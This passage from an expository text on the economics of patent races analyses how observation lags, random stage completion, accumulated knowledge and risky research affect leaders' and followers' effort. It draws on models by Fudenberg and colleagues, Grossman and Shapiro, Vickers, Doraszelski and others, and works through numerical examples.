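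A sprint costs more than two single steps, so a monopolist would again take one step at a time. Fudenberg and colleagues solve the model algebraically. In the example here, the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a sprint costs 12.

This lag is simple because each firm learns of all its rival's progress at the end of each period, so it never has to guess what its rival did in earlier periods. Grossman and Shapiro thought it realistic that firms would observe each other's progress late, but they left such lags out of their model because each firm would have to keep revising its beliefs about the other.

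### Level firms sprint

Like Osborne's race, this one is solved backwards from the finishing line. Suppose both firms have two steps left. If one sprints, the other must sprint too or lose. If both sprint, they finish together and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 − 12 = 38. If one goes slowly or does nothing, the other can win outright by sprinting and make 88. Sprinting is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. Both firms also sprint when they have only one step left, because the extra step would break a tie.

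The same reasoning applies when the firms are further from the finish. A firm that slows down while its rival sprints falls behind, and the next part of the proof shows that a trailing firm can expect no profit. If the firms are level and each needs n sprints to finish, each can expect a profit of 50 − 12n.

| Steps each firm has left | Sprints needed | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 38 |
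| 3 or 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 14 |
| 7 or 8 | 4 | 2 |

With nine steps left, each firm would need five sprints to finish. These would cost it 60, but an even chance of winning 100 is worth only 50, so firms that are level no longer both sprint all the way.

### One step behind

Now suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower four. No predictable choice is stable here. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would go slowly, but then the follower could sprint and draw level. If the follower were sure to sprint, the leader would sprint too and stay ahead, in which case the follower would do better to quit. Both firms therefore have to randomise, the leader between going slowly and sprinting, the follower between quitting and sprinting. (The follower never takes a single step, which could not bring it level with a leader that keeps moving.)

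Each firm's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options. Let p be the probability that the leader goes slowly. If it does, a follower that sprints draws level with two steps left, a position worth 38. If the leader sprints, the follower has spent 12 and is still one step behind, which is worth nothing. Quitting also yields nothing, so the follower is indifferent when

38p − 12 = 0,

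which gives p = 12/38, or about 0.32.

The leader's expected profit depends on both choices.

| | Follower quits | Follower sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes slowly | 85 | 33 |
| Leader sprints | 83 | 76 |

If the follower quits, a leader that takes only single steps finishes in three, at a total cost of 15. A leader that has already sprinted needs one more single step, for a total cost of 17. If the follower sprints and the leader takes a single step, the firms are level. That position is worth 38 to the leader, or 33 after paying 5 for the step. If both sprint, the leader is one step from the finish and still one step ahead. It could then guarantee a win by sprinting again, so the position is worth 88, or 76 after paying 12 for the first sprint.

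If q is the probability that the follower quits, the leader is indifferent when

85q + 33(1 − q) = 83q + 76(1 − q),

which gives q = 43/45, or about 0.96. The probability is so high because sprinting is cheap insurance for the leader. It costs an extra 2 if the follower quits and saves 43 if the follower sprints. If the follower chased more often than 2 times in 45, the leader would always sprint.

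The follower draws level in only about 1.4% of such cases, because it has to sprint in the same period that the leader goes slowly. The odds change somewhat over the course of the race.

| Steps the leader has left | Leader goes slowly | Follower quits | Follower draws level this period | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 86% | 3.4% | 88 |
| 3 | 32% | 96% | 1.4% | 82.7 |
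| 5 | 46% | 96% | 1.8% | 72.9 |
| 7 | 86% | 96% | 3.2% | 62.9 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60 |

When the leader has eight or more steps left, a follower one step behind quits at once. Even if it drew level, it could then gain at most 2, which would not cover the 12 it would have spent catching up. An observation lag therefore protects a follower only in the later part of the race.

Fudenberg and colleagues describe this unseen catching up as a form of leapfrogging. In the example, though, the follower can draw level in accumulated progress but never move ahead, because both firms then sprint to the finish and toss a coin. The lag has a larger effect on the leader's speed. With three steps left, a leader that could see its rival quit would go slowly from then on, but one that can't see this yet sprints 68% of the time.

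On average, the leader spends 9.8 in that period and the follower 0.5, compared with 12 for each firm when they are level. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment with randomly paired players and complete information, also found that effort was highest for players who were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Averages like these fit the model, but they could also come from followers who slow down without quitting.

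### Two steps behind

A follower two steps behind cannot draw level in one period unless the leader stops, which it has no reason to do. Even if the follower sprints and the leader takes a single step, the follower is still one step behind. Sprinting would cost it 12 and leave it in a position worth nothing, so it quits. The leader expects this and continues at its monopoly pace. The follower also quits when the gap is larger, because catching up would take even longer.

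This completes the pattern in Proposition 3. Each part of the argument uses the values already found for positions closer to the finish, so we can repeat the argument step by step back towards the start.

The follower's expected profit is zero however far behind it is. If it is two or more steps behind, it quits. If it is one step behind and randomises, it must expect the same profit from sprinting as from quitting, which is zero. If chasing were profitable, the follower would always chase, so the leader would always sprint and the chase would fail. The delay in seeing progress therefore gives the follower some chance of winning, but the cost of chasing cancels the value of that chance.

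### An early burst of spending

In a race of eight steps or fewer, two firms that start level sprint all the way. With eight steps, they finish in four periods and spend 96 between them, with one firm's entire effort duplicating the other's. A single firm would take eight periods and spend 40.

Longer races begin less predictably. When two tied firms have nine or more steps left, each randomises between doing nothing, going slowly and sprinting, and expects zero profit. In a twelve-step race, each firm sprints in the first period with 76% probability. Together they spend an average of 19.5 in that period, nearly four times what a single firm would spend. There is a 39% chance that they choose different speeds, which puts one firm a step or two ahead. The other then quits, because the leader still has at least ten steps left.

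If the firms choose the same speed, they remain level and the contest continues. In about 59% of twelve-step races, one firm gains a decisive lead before the final eight steps. In nearly all the others, the firms are still level at that point and sprint to the finish, where a coin toss decides the winner. Since each firm expects to break even, their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize, whereas a single firm would have spent 60 and kept 40.

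In longer races that start level, a burst of research is followed by the emergence of a monopolist. Fudenberg and colleagues describe this as a feature of every race that starts level, but in shorter ones neither firm quits before the finish, and each keeps a positive expected profit.

Small changes in the prize can also make the long races harder to predict. With a prize of 100 there is only one equilibrium, but with a prize of 110, firms that are level with nine steps left may settle into an asymmetric equilibrium in which only one of them expects a profit. The 1983 paper does not say which firm gets the better role. A follower two or more steps behind still quits in all these equilibria.

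### A shorter lag

To test how much the lag matters, Fudenberg and colleagues halved the length of a period while keeping the speeds and the total amount of work the same. In each shorter period, a firm can take half a step at a cost of 2.5 or a full step at a cost of 6.

In the earlier example, the leader has three steps left and the follower has four. Under the original lag, the follower could sprint for a full period and draw level before the leader noticed. With the shorter lag, the leader finds out halfway through, when it has two and a half steps left and the follower has three. The leader is still ahead and can respond, so the follower quits immediately, as it would have under the original lag if it were two steps behind.

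A follower now competes only if it is no more than half a step behind. If the leader has three steps left and the follower three and a half, the follower quits with 98% probability and the leader sprints with 81% probability. Halving the lag again would reduce the critical deficit to a quarter of a step. As the lag approaches zero, any given deficit eventually becomes too large for the follower to compete, and the result converges on epsilon-preemption. Level firms still sprint from eight steps out, which takes as long as before.

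The critical deficit can also be expressed in time. A follower one step behind needs one period at the slow pace to reach the leader's current position. A follower therefore competes only if the leader's time lead, measured at that pace, is no longer than the observation lag. If firms learned of each other's progress three months late, a four-month lead would be decisive.

The two lengths of time match because a sprint is exactly twice as fast as the monopoly pace. A firm that could sprint at three times that pace would gain two steps on a slow leader in one period. The important quantity is the number of steps the follower can gain before the leader finds out, which depends on both the lag and the difference in speed.

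### A larger prize

A larger prize makes firms compete over a longer stretch of the race when they are level or one step apart, but it makes no difference once the gap is two steps or more. If the prize doubles to 200, level firms sprint from sixteen steps from the finish instead of eight, and a follower one step behind may still chase when the leader has fifteen steps left instead of seven. Fudenberg and colleagues mention longer patents and looser antitrust rules as ways a prize might grow. They conclude that the extra competition is wasteful unless society gains enough from having the invention sooner.

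The leader also becomes more cautious about going slowly. With three steps left and the follower one step behind, the leader goes slowly with a probability of 12/88, or about 14%, compared with 32% before.

In the equations of Fudenberg and colleagues, a larger prize makes a follower that was already competing more likely to quit, although they say that it increases the follower's expected effort and therefore the likelihood of leapfrogging. In the same position, the probability that the follower quits rises from 43/45 to 93/95, or from 96% to 98%, and its chance of drawing level falls from 1.4% to 0.3%. The leader now has more to lose if it is caught, so it would always sprint unless the follower were even more likely to quit. The follower does try harder in positions where it would previously have quit outright, so a larger prize extends the part of the race in which it might chase, but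 makes a chase less likely near the finish.

### Long lags and uncertain discovery

Fudenberg and colleagues expected that a small disadvantage would no longer leave a follower with nothing if discovery is uncertain enough and the lag in seeing a rival's progress is long enough. In the step race, the leader can defeat any chase by sprinting, so the follower expects no profit. But if discovery depends on luck, the follower may succeed first however fast the leader works.

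They illustrate this with Lee and Wilde's race, in which each firm chooses its effort once. That assumption would be reasonable if the lag were so long that no firm learned of a rival's progress before the race ended. In the earlier example with a prize of 36, two firms that have finished preparing each expect to gain 8. If one of them had a hazard rate of 0.45 a year instead of 0.5, its expected gain would fall to 6.5, still well above zero. However, both firms would also profit if they could watch each other constantly, so this example does not isolate the effect of the lag.

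*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies the extreme case in which a firm never sees its rival's progress. Each firm needs two breakthroughs, which arrive at random, and can vary its effort continuously. As time passes, a firm without a breakthrough becomes more convinced that its rival has one, so it gradually reduces its effort. It never becomes certain, because a rival that had made its first breakthrough long ago would probably have finished by now. After its own first breakthrough, a firm works harder, and its effort keeps rising.

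Secrecy can even leave the follower better off than the leader. Kocourek considers a race in which everyone knows that firm A has made its first breakthrough, while firm B starts without one and works in secret. If B then makes its first breakthrough, the two firms are level, but only B knows this. From then on, B works harder than A and has a higher expected profit. However, the model does not show whether secrecy keeps a follower in the race. It assumes that a small amount of research costs almost nothing, so a follower always does some, even when nothing is secret.

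*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) offers a more direct comparison, analysing the same race with and without secrecy. The leader has already made one of the two breakthroughs it needs, and the chaser has made none. The organiser either announces the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or says nothing until somebody wins. The chaser gives up if it has no breakthrough by a certain time, and that time is never earlier with secrecy than without it. An announcement would prompt the leader to start working sooner, which makes catching up less valuable. This is close to the effect of the lag in the 1983 model, although Chen and Liu's leader tends to procrastinate and their race has a fixed deadline.

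Secrecy also slows a different kind of preemption, in which a firm patents early for fear that its rival will patent first. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), each firm's invention improves at random, and the firm decides when to stop improving it and file for a patent. If each firm can see how good the other's invention is, both are willing to file sooner, with less valuable inventions. When progress is private, neither knows how close the other is to filing, so the pressure to file builds only gradually and the race lasts longer on average.

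All these models take the rules of disclosure as given, but firms may be able to choose what rivals see. In another version of Kocourek's race, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough without giving away the technology. This discourages a rival that has not made a breakthrough but makes one that has work harder. Firms therefore reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is difficult and the rival is likely to remain behind for a long time, and they stay silent when research is easy.

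Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, examine firms that can either develop a product with existing technology or look for a faster method first. A firm that sees its rival find a faster method may abandon its own search and try to finish quickly with the old one. It cannot respond this way if it does not know about the discovery. The discoverer could patent the method and charge its rival for a licence, but the patent would alert the rival. Kim and Poggi find that firms keep the method secret when the prize is large and the law strongly protects firms that were using a technology before someone else patented it.

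## When stages are completed at random

An observation lag lets a follower catch up unseen. If a project has several stages and nobody knows how long each will take, a follower can also overtake by luck, even when its rivals can see its progress. In the second model in the 1983 paper, a firm must first make a preliminary invention, such as a workable concept, and then turn it into something it can patent. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage.

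A firm with less experience may complete a stage first. This puts it ahead in accumulated progress, which counts as leapfrogging even though it happens by luck.

### A race with room for one that both firms enter

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 a year in each of two stages, research costs 4.2 a year, the prize is worth 10 and there is no discounting. A firm working alone takes two years on average, spends 8.4 and gains 1.6. If two firms start together and neither quits, each expects to lose 0.25. This is a natural monopoly race, so we might expect one firm to leave at the start.

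Working backwards shows why neither does. While both firms are active, each is equally likely to make the next breakthrough, which comes after half a year on average. That half-year costs each firm 2.1.

| Position | Expected profit from then on |
|---|---|
| Both firms in stage two | 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 each |
| One firm alone in stage two | 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 |
| In stage one against a rival in stage two, if both stay | 1.45 − 2.1 = −0.65 |
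| Both firms in stage one, if the loser of the stage quits | 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8 each |

A firm that falls behind in stage one has an even chance of drawing level, but being level is worth only 2.9. Staying in would lose it 0.65, so it quits when its rival completes the stage. The winner then has the second stage to itself, which is worth 5.8. Both firms enter because an even chance of 5.8 is worth more than the cost of half a year's research.

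The two firms together spend 8.4 on average, the same as one firm would spend alone, and they finish in a year and a half instead of two years. With a constant hazard rate, two laboratories working for half a year have the same chance of a breakthrough as one working for a year. A follower's stage-one research adds nothing once its rival has completed that stage. If neither firm ever quit, this research would cost 2.1 on average, turning a joint profit of 1.6 into a joint loss of 0.5.

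### What a slight lead does in the first stage

In this example, a firm can fall behind only by a whole stage. In Proposition 2 of the 1983 paper, smaller leads are also possible because the first-stage hazard rate rises with experience and one firm has a head start. The second-stage rate stays constant.

If its rival passes the first stage, a firm quits if its own first-stage experience is below a critical level, and otherwise stays and tries to catch up. Depending on the costs, the prize and the hazard rates, the follower quits at the start, races until a certain date, or stays in the race unless the leader passes the first stage early enough.

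In the simplest case, no amount of experience makes it profitable to chase a rival in stage two. In the example, that would require a hazard rate above 4.2/2.9, or about 1.45 a year. If the hazard rate never gets that high, the first stage is a separate race for a prize of 5.8, and the reasoning of Proposition 1 applies to it. Suppose each firm must prepare for some weeks before its first-stage hazard rate jumps from zero to 1. If preparation takes less than about 10 weeks, the first stage is profitable for two firms, and a follower that starts a day late competes until one of them completes the stage. If preparation takes between about 10 and 20 weeks, the first stage is profitable for only one firm, and the same follower quits at once. Random completion can therefore prevent epsilon-preemption, but it does not always do so.

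If experience can reach the critical level, the follower's prospects worsen when the leader reaches it. Before then, a follower that completes the stage first drives the leader out and gets the full monopoly value. Afterwards, completing the stage first is worth less because the leader would stay and try to catch up. Its value also falls over time, because the leader becomes ever more likely to complete the stage soon. When the leader reaches the critical level, the follower quits if it would lose money by staying to the end. Otherwise it carries on, unless the leader completes the stage before the follower reaches the critical level.

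If the two stages cost the same to run, a tiny lead cannot make the follower quit on that date. A firm at the critical level breaks even against a rival in stage two, so it must expect a profit against one still in stage one. A firm only a day short of that level also expects a profit against a rival in stage one. A follower will therefore quit partway through the first stage only if the lead is more than tiny.

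The order of the stages does not matter much. If the hazard rate is constant in the first stage and rises in the second, both firms again compete in the first stage. When one passes, the other quits either immediately or after a fixed time without success. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that epsilon-preemption can return. Suppose the second stage has room for only one firm, so the first stage is in effect a race for the monopoly profit. If firms can raise their effort until competition uses up that profit, a slight lead in the first stage again decides the race.

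Later summaries often omit these distinctions. *Hail Mary Pass* lists the 1983 paper among those in which a slight advantage makes the opponent drop out immediately. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, cite it for the claim that an early advantage is enough to turn a race into a monopoly, though they add elsewhere that the result depends on leapfrogging. In the 1983 paper, the single-stage model produces epsilon-preemption, and random stages are one of two things that can prevent it. A reader of the summaries could conclude instead that dividing research into stages produces it. The multi-stage races that do produce it are those without luck, such as Harris and Vickers's race in turns, where a leader can make sure that it stays ahead.

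### Letting firms choose their effort

A firm in Proposition 2 works at full speed or not at all, so if it falls behind, it cannot just slow down. It can in Grossman and Shapiro's model, which adds one intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race. The two stages are equally difficult, and each firm always knows which stage its rival has reached. A firm achieves a hazard rate of x by spending c(x) a year, which includes a fixed cost of staying in the race. Each further increase in x costs more than the one before.

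Write U₁₁ for a firm's expected profit when both firms have passed the first stage, U₁₀ for the leader's when only one has, U₀₁ for the follower's, and U₀₀ for each firm's at the start. The hazard rates x₁₁, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₀₀ follow the same pattern. A position in the race is like an asset, whose annual return must equal its running income plus its expected gains and losses. For a firm in the final stage with a hazard rate of x, against a level rival with a hazard rate of y, this means

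rU = −c(x) + x(V − U) − yU.

Solving such an equation for each position gives

U₁₁ = (x₁₁V − c(x₁₁)) / (r + 2x₁₁),

U₁₀ = (x₁₀V + x₀₁U₁₁ − c(x₁₀)) / (r + x₁₀ + x₀₁),

U₀₁ = (x₀₁U₁₁ − c(x₀₁)) / (r + x₁₀ + x₀₁),

U₀₀ = (x₀₀(U₁₀ + U₀₁) − c(x₀₀)) / (r + 2x₀₀).

In each position, a firm raises its effort until the marginal cost, c′(x), equals its gain from a breakthrough. That gain is V − U₁₁ for a level firm in stage two, V − U₁₀ for the leader, U₁₁ − U₀₁ for the follower and U₁₀ − U₀₀ for a firm at the start.

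A breakthrough would bring the follower level with the leader, a position worth U₁₁. The follower quits if U₁₁ is less than a, the lowest possible value of c(x)/x, which is the cost of a breakthrough at the most economical speed. In the fixed-speed example, U₁₁ was 2.9 and a was 4.2. Because U₁₁ is always less than half the prize, a firm can sensibly start a race that it will abandon if it falls a stage behind.

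### Why the leader works harder

The leader is working towards the whole prize and the follower only towards a level race, which suggests that the leader will make more effort. Grossman and Shapiro prove it by contradiction. Since marginal cost rises with effort, x₁₀ is greater than x₀₁ exactly when V − U₁₀ is greater than U₁₁ − U₀₁. Substituting the value equations turns this condition into

x₀₁(V − 2U₁₁) + r(V − U₁₁) + (x₀₁ − x₁₀)U₁₁ + c(x₁₀) − c(x₀₁) > 0.

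Suppose that the follower worked at least as hard as the leader. The first two terms would add up to more than zero, because U₁₁ is less than half of V. Because marginal cost rises, the follower's extra spending, c(x₀₁) − c(x₁₀), would be at most (x₀₁ − x₁₀) times its marginal cost, which is U₁₁ − U₀₁. The remaining terms would therefore add up to at least (x₀₁ − x₁₀)U₀₁, which is not negative. The whole expression would then be positive, which would mean that the leader worked harder, contrary to the assumption.

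So a race where the follower stays shows increasing dominance. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, there is no discounting, and a hazard rate of x costs 5 + 20x² a year. The table also shows how much better off a firm would be if it made the next breakthrough than if its rival did.

| Position | Hazard rate | Annual spending | At stake in the next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in stage one | 0.97 | 24 | 53 |
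| Leader | 1.07 | 28 | 69 |
| Follower | 0.68 | 14 | 31 |
| Level in stage two | 1.72 | 64 | 100 |

The follower spends half as much as the leader but has a 39% chance of making the next breakthrough. If it does, both firms raise their effort sharply. Grossman and Shapiro show that this always happens when a follower draws level. The leader wins the race about 80% of the time.

If the fixed cost rises from 5 to 12 a year, the follower quits, because being level in stage two is then worth 28.8 and the cheapest breakthrough costs 31.0. The follower switches from working less to quitting at a fixed cost of about 10.7. Without a fixed cost, the follower would always do some research. A larger prize also keeps the follower in, unlike in the race of Harris and Vickers.

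### Whether a lead speeds a firm up

It is clear how the leader's effort compares with the follower's, but not how either firm's effort compares with its own earlier effort. Taking the lead affects a firm's effort in two opposite ways. The pure progress effect raises effort because the prize is now closer. A firm that discounts the future loses more from delaying a large profit when that profit is near, so it speeds up with every completed stage even if it has no rival. Without discounting, this effect disappears. Weaker rivalry lowers effort, because each firm in this race works harder when its rival does. A leader whose rival slows down or leaves therefore has less reason to hurry.

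With the fixed cost of 12, only the second effect is present, and it is strong. Each firm has a hazard rate of 1.30 in the first stage, and the winner slows to 0.77 once its rival has left. With the fixed cost of 5, the leader speeds up slightly even without discounting, because the follower is still active and the leader has more at stake than at the start.

Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with costs of f + xᵉ, where f is the fixed cost and a higher e makes hurrying more expensive. They varied the prize from 20 to 500, f from 10 to 200, e from 1.5 to 8 and the discount rate from 0 to 100. The limits of their computer largely determined these ranges, so we cannot infer from the simulations how common each outcome is in real industries. The follower was most likely to quit when the prize was small or when the fixed cost, e or the discount rate was high. If it stayed, it reduced its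 effort in every simulation. The leader usually increased its effort, although it slowed down in some cases with a low e. When the follower quit, the leader sped up if the discount rate or e was high.

A follower may also work harder after falling behind, as Grossman and Shapiro show with a race in which firms have only two speeds. Suppose the slow speed gives a hazard rate of 1 and costs nothing, the fast speed gives a hazard rate of 2 and costs 28 a year, and the prize is worth 100. In one equilibrium, both firms start slowly and switch to the fast speed once either passes the first stage. Being behind discourages the follower, but the leader's acceleration pushes it to speed up, and here the second effect is just strong enough to outweigh the first.

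The leader may prefer to give up its lead by licensing its first-stage result to the follower for a fee. The licence changes the firms' joint profit from U₁₀ + U₀₁ to 2U₁₁. With the fixed cost of 5, joint profit rises slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8, because the follower no longer has to repeat the leader's work. With the fixed cost of 12, it would fall from 69.0 to 57.7, because the licence would bring back a competitor that had left. A patent on the first-stage result would instead force the follower out, even where it would otherwise have stayed.

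### When a rival's success is good news

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the firms know that the project can succeed. Dosis and Muthoo study a two-stage race in which it may be impossible. Both firms grow more pessimistic as they fail, until one of them completes the first stage. That success puts its rival behind but also proves that the project is feasible. A firm that has paused can resume later, including after its rival succeeds.

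Dosis and Muthoo illustrate this with high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. Hundreds of scientists joined the search after Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic superconductor of this kind in 1986 and another team presented one that worked at a much higher temperature.

The good news does not always keep the follower in. If each firm has a probability p of success in each period and pays c per period, the follower stays only if the product is worth more than

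2c/(p(2 − p)) + 2c/(p(1 − p)).

With a 10% chance of success and a cost of 1, a follower quits unless the product is worth more than 32.7.

A slightly more valuable product can attract less research. Once the product's value passes the threshold, the leader faces a competitor in the second stage, and its expected profit falls from 22.7 to 17.2. Being first to complete the first stage is therefore less attractive, so firms give up on an unproven project sooner. They stop when they think the chance that it is feasible has fallen below 58%, compared with 44% just under the threshold.

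### Longer races

With more than two stages, a lead can vary in size, so we can see how effort changes as the gap widens. Vickers solved two such races in his thesis. In both, a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 a year and there is no discounting. There is no fixed cost either, so neither player quits entirely.

The first race is a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a certain number of steps ahead. Only the gap between the players matters, which makes an exact solution possible. A player n steps ahead exerts 2^(−n(n−1)/2) times the effort of a level player, where n is negative for the follower. When the gap is one step, the leader works as hard as when the players were level, and the follower works half as hard. When it is two steps, the leader works half as hard as when level, and the follower an eighth as hard. The leader's chance of taking the next step is 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ), or 67% with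 a one-step lead and 80% with a two-step lead. If winning takes a three-step lead, a player one step ahead wins 81% of the time, and a player two steps ahead wins 96% of the time.

Few economic contests work like a tug-of-war, so Vickers also computed an ordinary three-step race. The hazard rates below are for a prize worth 1.

| Steps left for leader and follower | Leader's hazard rate | Follower's hazard rate | Leader's chance of winning |
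|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 77% |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |

Players work hardest when they are level near the end. A leader can slow down as it nears the finish. If the follower still has three steps to go, the leader works much harder with two steps left than with one, because its lead is less secure with two left.

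Follower discouragement in these races is gradual. A follower with two steps left, facing a leader with one step left, still wins about a fifth of the time, and its position is worth 8% of the prize. In most deterministic races, the same follower would give up. But whenever the two are unequal, the leader is more likely to take the next step, so the gap tends to grow.

Vickers warned that he had used one special cost function and did not claim general results. Harris and Vickers (1987) developed both models further in *Racing with Uncertainty*. They found that in the tug-of-war, the leader again makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. They could show this for the ordinary race only under certain conditions. In *Racing under uncertainty*, Cao (2014) found a similar discouragement effect in a continuous version of the race, with a broader class of cost functions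 and players who may differ.

The size of the steps also matters. In Vickers's tug-of-war, dividing the distance needed to win into more, smaller steps makes both players' efforts fall off sooner, because a lead of a given distance then contains more steps and one lucky step counts for less. Similarly, in the model with risky moves in *Hail Mary Pass*, the gap at which the follower quits shrinks to zero as the randomness disappears.

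### Many battles without luck

If luck in each stage is what keeps a follower in the race, removing it should bring back sudden quitting even when the race has many stages. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) provides this comparison. Its players also need to get a certain number of wins ahead, but, as in *Multi-battle contests*, whoever spends more on a battle always wins it. Both players discount the future.

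Suppose each player starts three wins from victory, values the prize at 100 and discounts it by 10% for each battle they have to wait. Each spends 36 on average in the first battle, so their combined spending equals the present value of the prize. The loser then gives up because, as in *Multi-battle contests*, drawing level again would be worth nothing. The winner takes the remaining battles without spending anything.

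When the players value the prize differently, they fight in at most two neighbouring positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states. If one player in the example values the prize at 120 and the other still values it at 100, they fight when they are level and when the weaker player is one win ahead. In every other position, one of them wins unopposed. If the stronger player values the prize at 200, the weaker one resists only when it is one win from victory.

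Patience increases the stronger player's advantage. With a discount of only 1% per battle, a valuation of 120 against 100 has the same effect as 200 against 100 did before. Delay now reduces the value of winning only slightly, so the stronger player loses little by having further to go.

### Evidence from the laboratory

The theory of races with random stages predicts that leaders will spend more than followers and that competition will fade as the gap widens. An experiment reported in *Racing with uncertainty*, which shares its title with the 1987 paper, tested that paper's multi-stage race and found little support for either prediction. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap grew. Level players did invest more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so this may have had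 nothing to do with being level.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, leaders did make more effort, and players who started behind won less often. The two experiments used different races, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether people who fall slightly behind cut their effort as readily as the models predict.

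## How a follower can catch up

In most of the races described so far, a follower that stays in works less than the leader, so it needs luck or a rival that reacts late to win. Doraszelski thought that real followers often work harder than the leader, and built a model in which they have good reason to.

### Knowledge that works by itself

In Doraszelski's race, a discovery can come from a firm's current research or from what it has already learned. A firm's stock of knowledge, z, changes at the rate

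ż = u − δz,

where u is its current research effort and δ is the rate at which it loses knowledge, for instance because staff leave. Its hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ.

Here λ measures how much current effort helps and γ how much accumulated knowledge helps. If the exponent ψ is 1, every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate. If ψ is greater than 1, each unit adds more than the one before. If γ is zero, knowledge has no effect and the race is memoryless.

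We can picture z as the number of experiments still running. A laboratory with many bacterial cultures already growing may make the discovery next month even if it starts no new ones.

As in Grossman and Shapiro's race, a firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals

λ(V − U) + ∂U/∂z,

where V is the winner's prize and U is the firm's expected profit from its present position. The first term is the benefit of a better chance of discovery now, and the second is the value of adding to its knowledge. A firm that already knows a great deal will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from further effort and can afford to spend less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It would occur even if the firm had no rival.

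A simplified example shows why the follower may outspend the leader. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, there is no discounting, and neither firm's knowledge changes during the race. Knowledge alone gives the leader a hazard rate of 1 a year and the follower 0.5. Either firm can add x to its hazard rate by spending 50x² a year. In equilibrium, the leader's position is worth 52 and the follower's 36. An immediate discovery would therefore gain the leader 48 and the follower 64, so the follower spends 20.7 a year and the leader 11.5. The leader still wins 56% of the time, because the follower's extra effort closes only part of the gap in hazard rates.

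In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a follower's next breakthrough only brings it level. Here it wins the whole prize.

Doraszelski could not solve the full model algebraically, so he computed it for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. When ψ was 1, apart from a few cases with numerical problems, the follower outspent the leader in every position and the gap in knowledge always narrowed, though it did not necessarily close before the race ended. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower would win only 14% of races that ended almost immediately, but it wins 28% of all races. The leader can reduce its effort because it loses only a modest part of its advantage by doing so.

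### When knowledge has increasing returns

The result changes if ψ is 2, because knowledge then becomes more productive as a firm accumulates it. A leader has a stronger reason to keep learning, while a follower with little knowledge gains little from adding a little more. In Doraszelski's example, each firm's knowledge eventually settles at about 0.54. The follower spends less than the leader early in the race, and is certain to spend more only once the firms' combined knowledge reaches about 0.64.

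If the leader starts with half the final amount of knowledge and the follower with none, the follower initially spends less than the leader. The follower then raises its spending sharply while the leader cuts back, until the follower is spending more. The knowledge gap narrows, partly because a firm with more knowledge also forgets more.

With ψ = 2, the follower outspends the leader in every position in only 13% of the parameter sets, although the gap always narrows in 68%. Across both halves of the exercise, action-reaction holds throughout in a little over half of the sets. Doraszelski chose the parameter values to cover a wide range, so the percentages do not measure how common each pattern is in real industries.

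The value of ψ also affects when competition is fiercest. If ψ is 1, the firms' combined spending for a given total amount of knowledge is highest when their knowledge is unequal. If ψ is 2, in 74% of cases it is highest when they are level. This second result is closer to what Vickers found in races with stages.

### Discouraged but still spending more

In Doraszelski's model, when only past effort affects the hazard rate, the follower always cuts its spending as its rival's knowledge grows, but it still spends more than the leader. Follower discouragement and action-reaction can therefore occur in the same race.

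If current effort matters too, a follower with enough knowledge of its own may respond to a rival's progress by spending more, because the race is then likely to end soon and the firm would not have to keep up the extra effort for long. The response also depends on the size of the prize. In an example with ψ = 1, firms always spent less after a rival made progress when Doraszelski cut the prize to a tenth of its original value, and always spent more when he raised it tenfold.

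The model cannot show whether a slight lead would drive the follower out because it has no fixed cost and neither firm ever quits entirely, as in Vickers's races with random stages.

The result also depends on knowledge producing discoveries without current effort. Doraszelski points out that if knowledge were useful only in combination with current effort, the race would move towards increasing dominance. In the simplified example, suppose instead that a unit of effort adds 1 to the leader's hazard rate and 0.5 to the follower's, and that knowledge does nothing by itself.

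| Effect of knowledge | Leader's annual spending | Follower's annual spending | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the hazard rate by itself | 11.5 | 20.7 | 56% |
| Makes current effort more productive | 10.9 | 8.4 | 70% |

The leader knows twice as much as the follower in both cases. Which firm works harder depends on whether that knowledge replaces further research or makes it more productive.

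### Gambling on a risky project

A follower can also try a less predictable approach than the leader's. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass*, each firm pays c a year and chooses between steady research, which produces one unit of progress a year, and risky research, which produces 1 + π units a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Only the firm that is ahead can make the discovery, which it does at hazard rate λ. A firm that quits cannot return.

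If both firms play safe, the gap between them never changes, so the follower pays for research without any chance of winning. A gamble might put it ahead. If the gamble goes badly, the follower can quit with zero future profit, however far behind it has fallen. Because it gains more from good luck than it loses from bad luck, a follower that stays in the race always gambles, even if the risky approach is slower on average. The leader has a valuable position to protect, so it plays safe unless the risky approach is faster on average.

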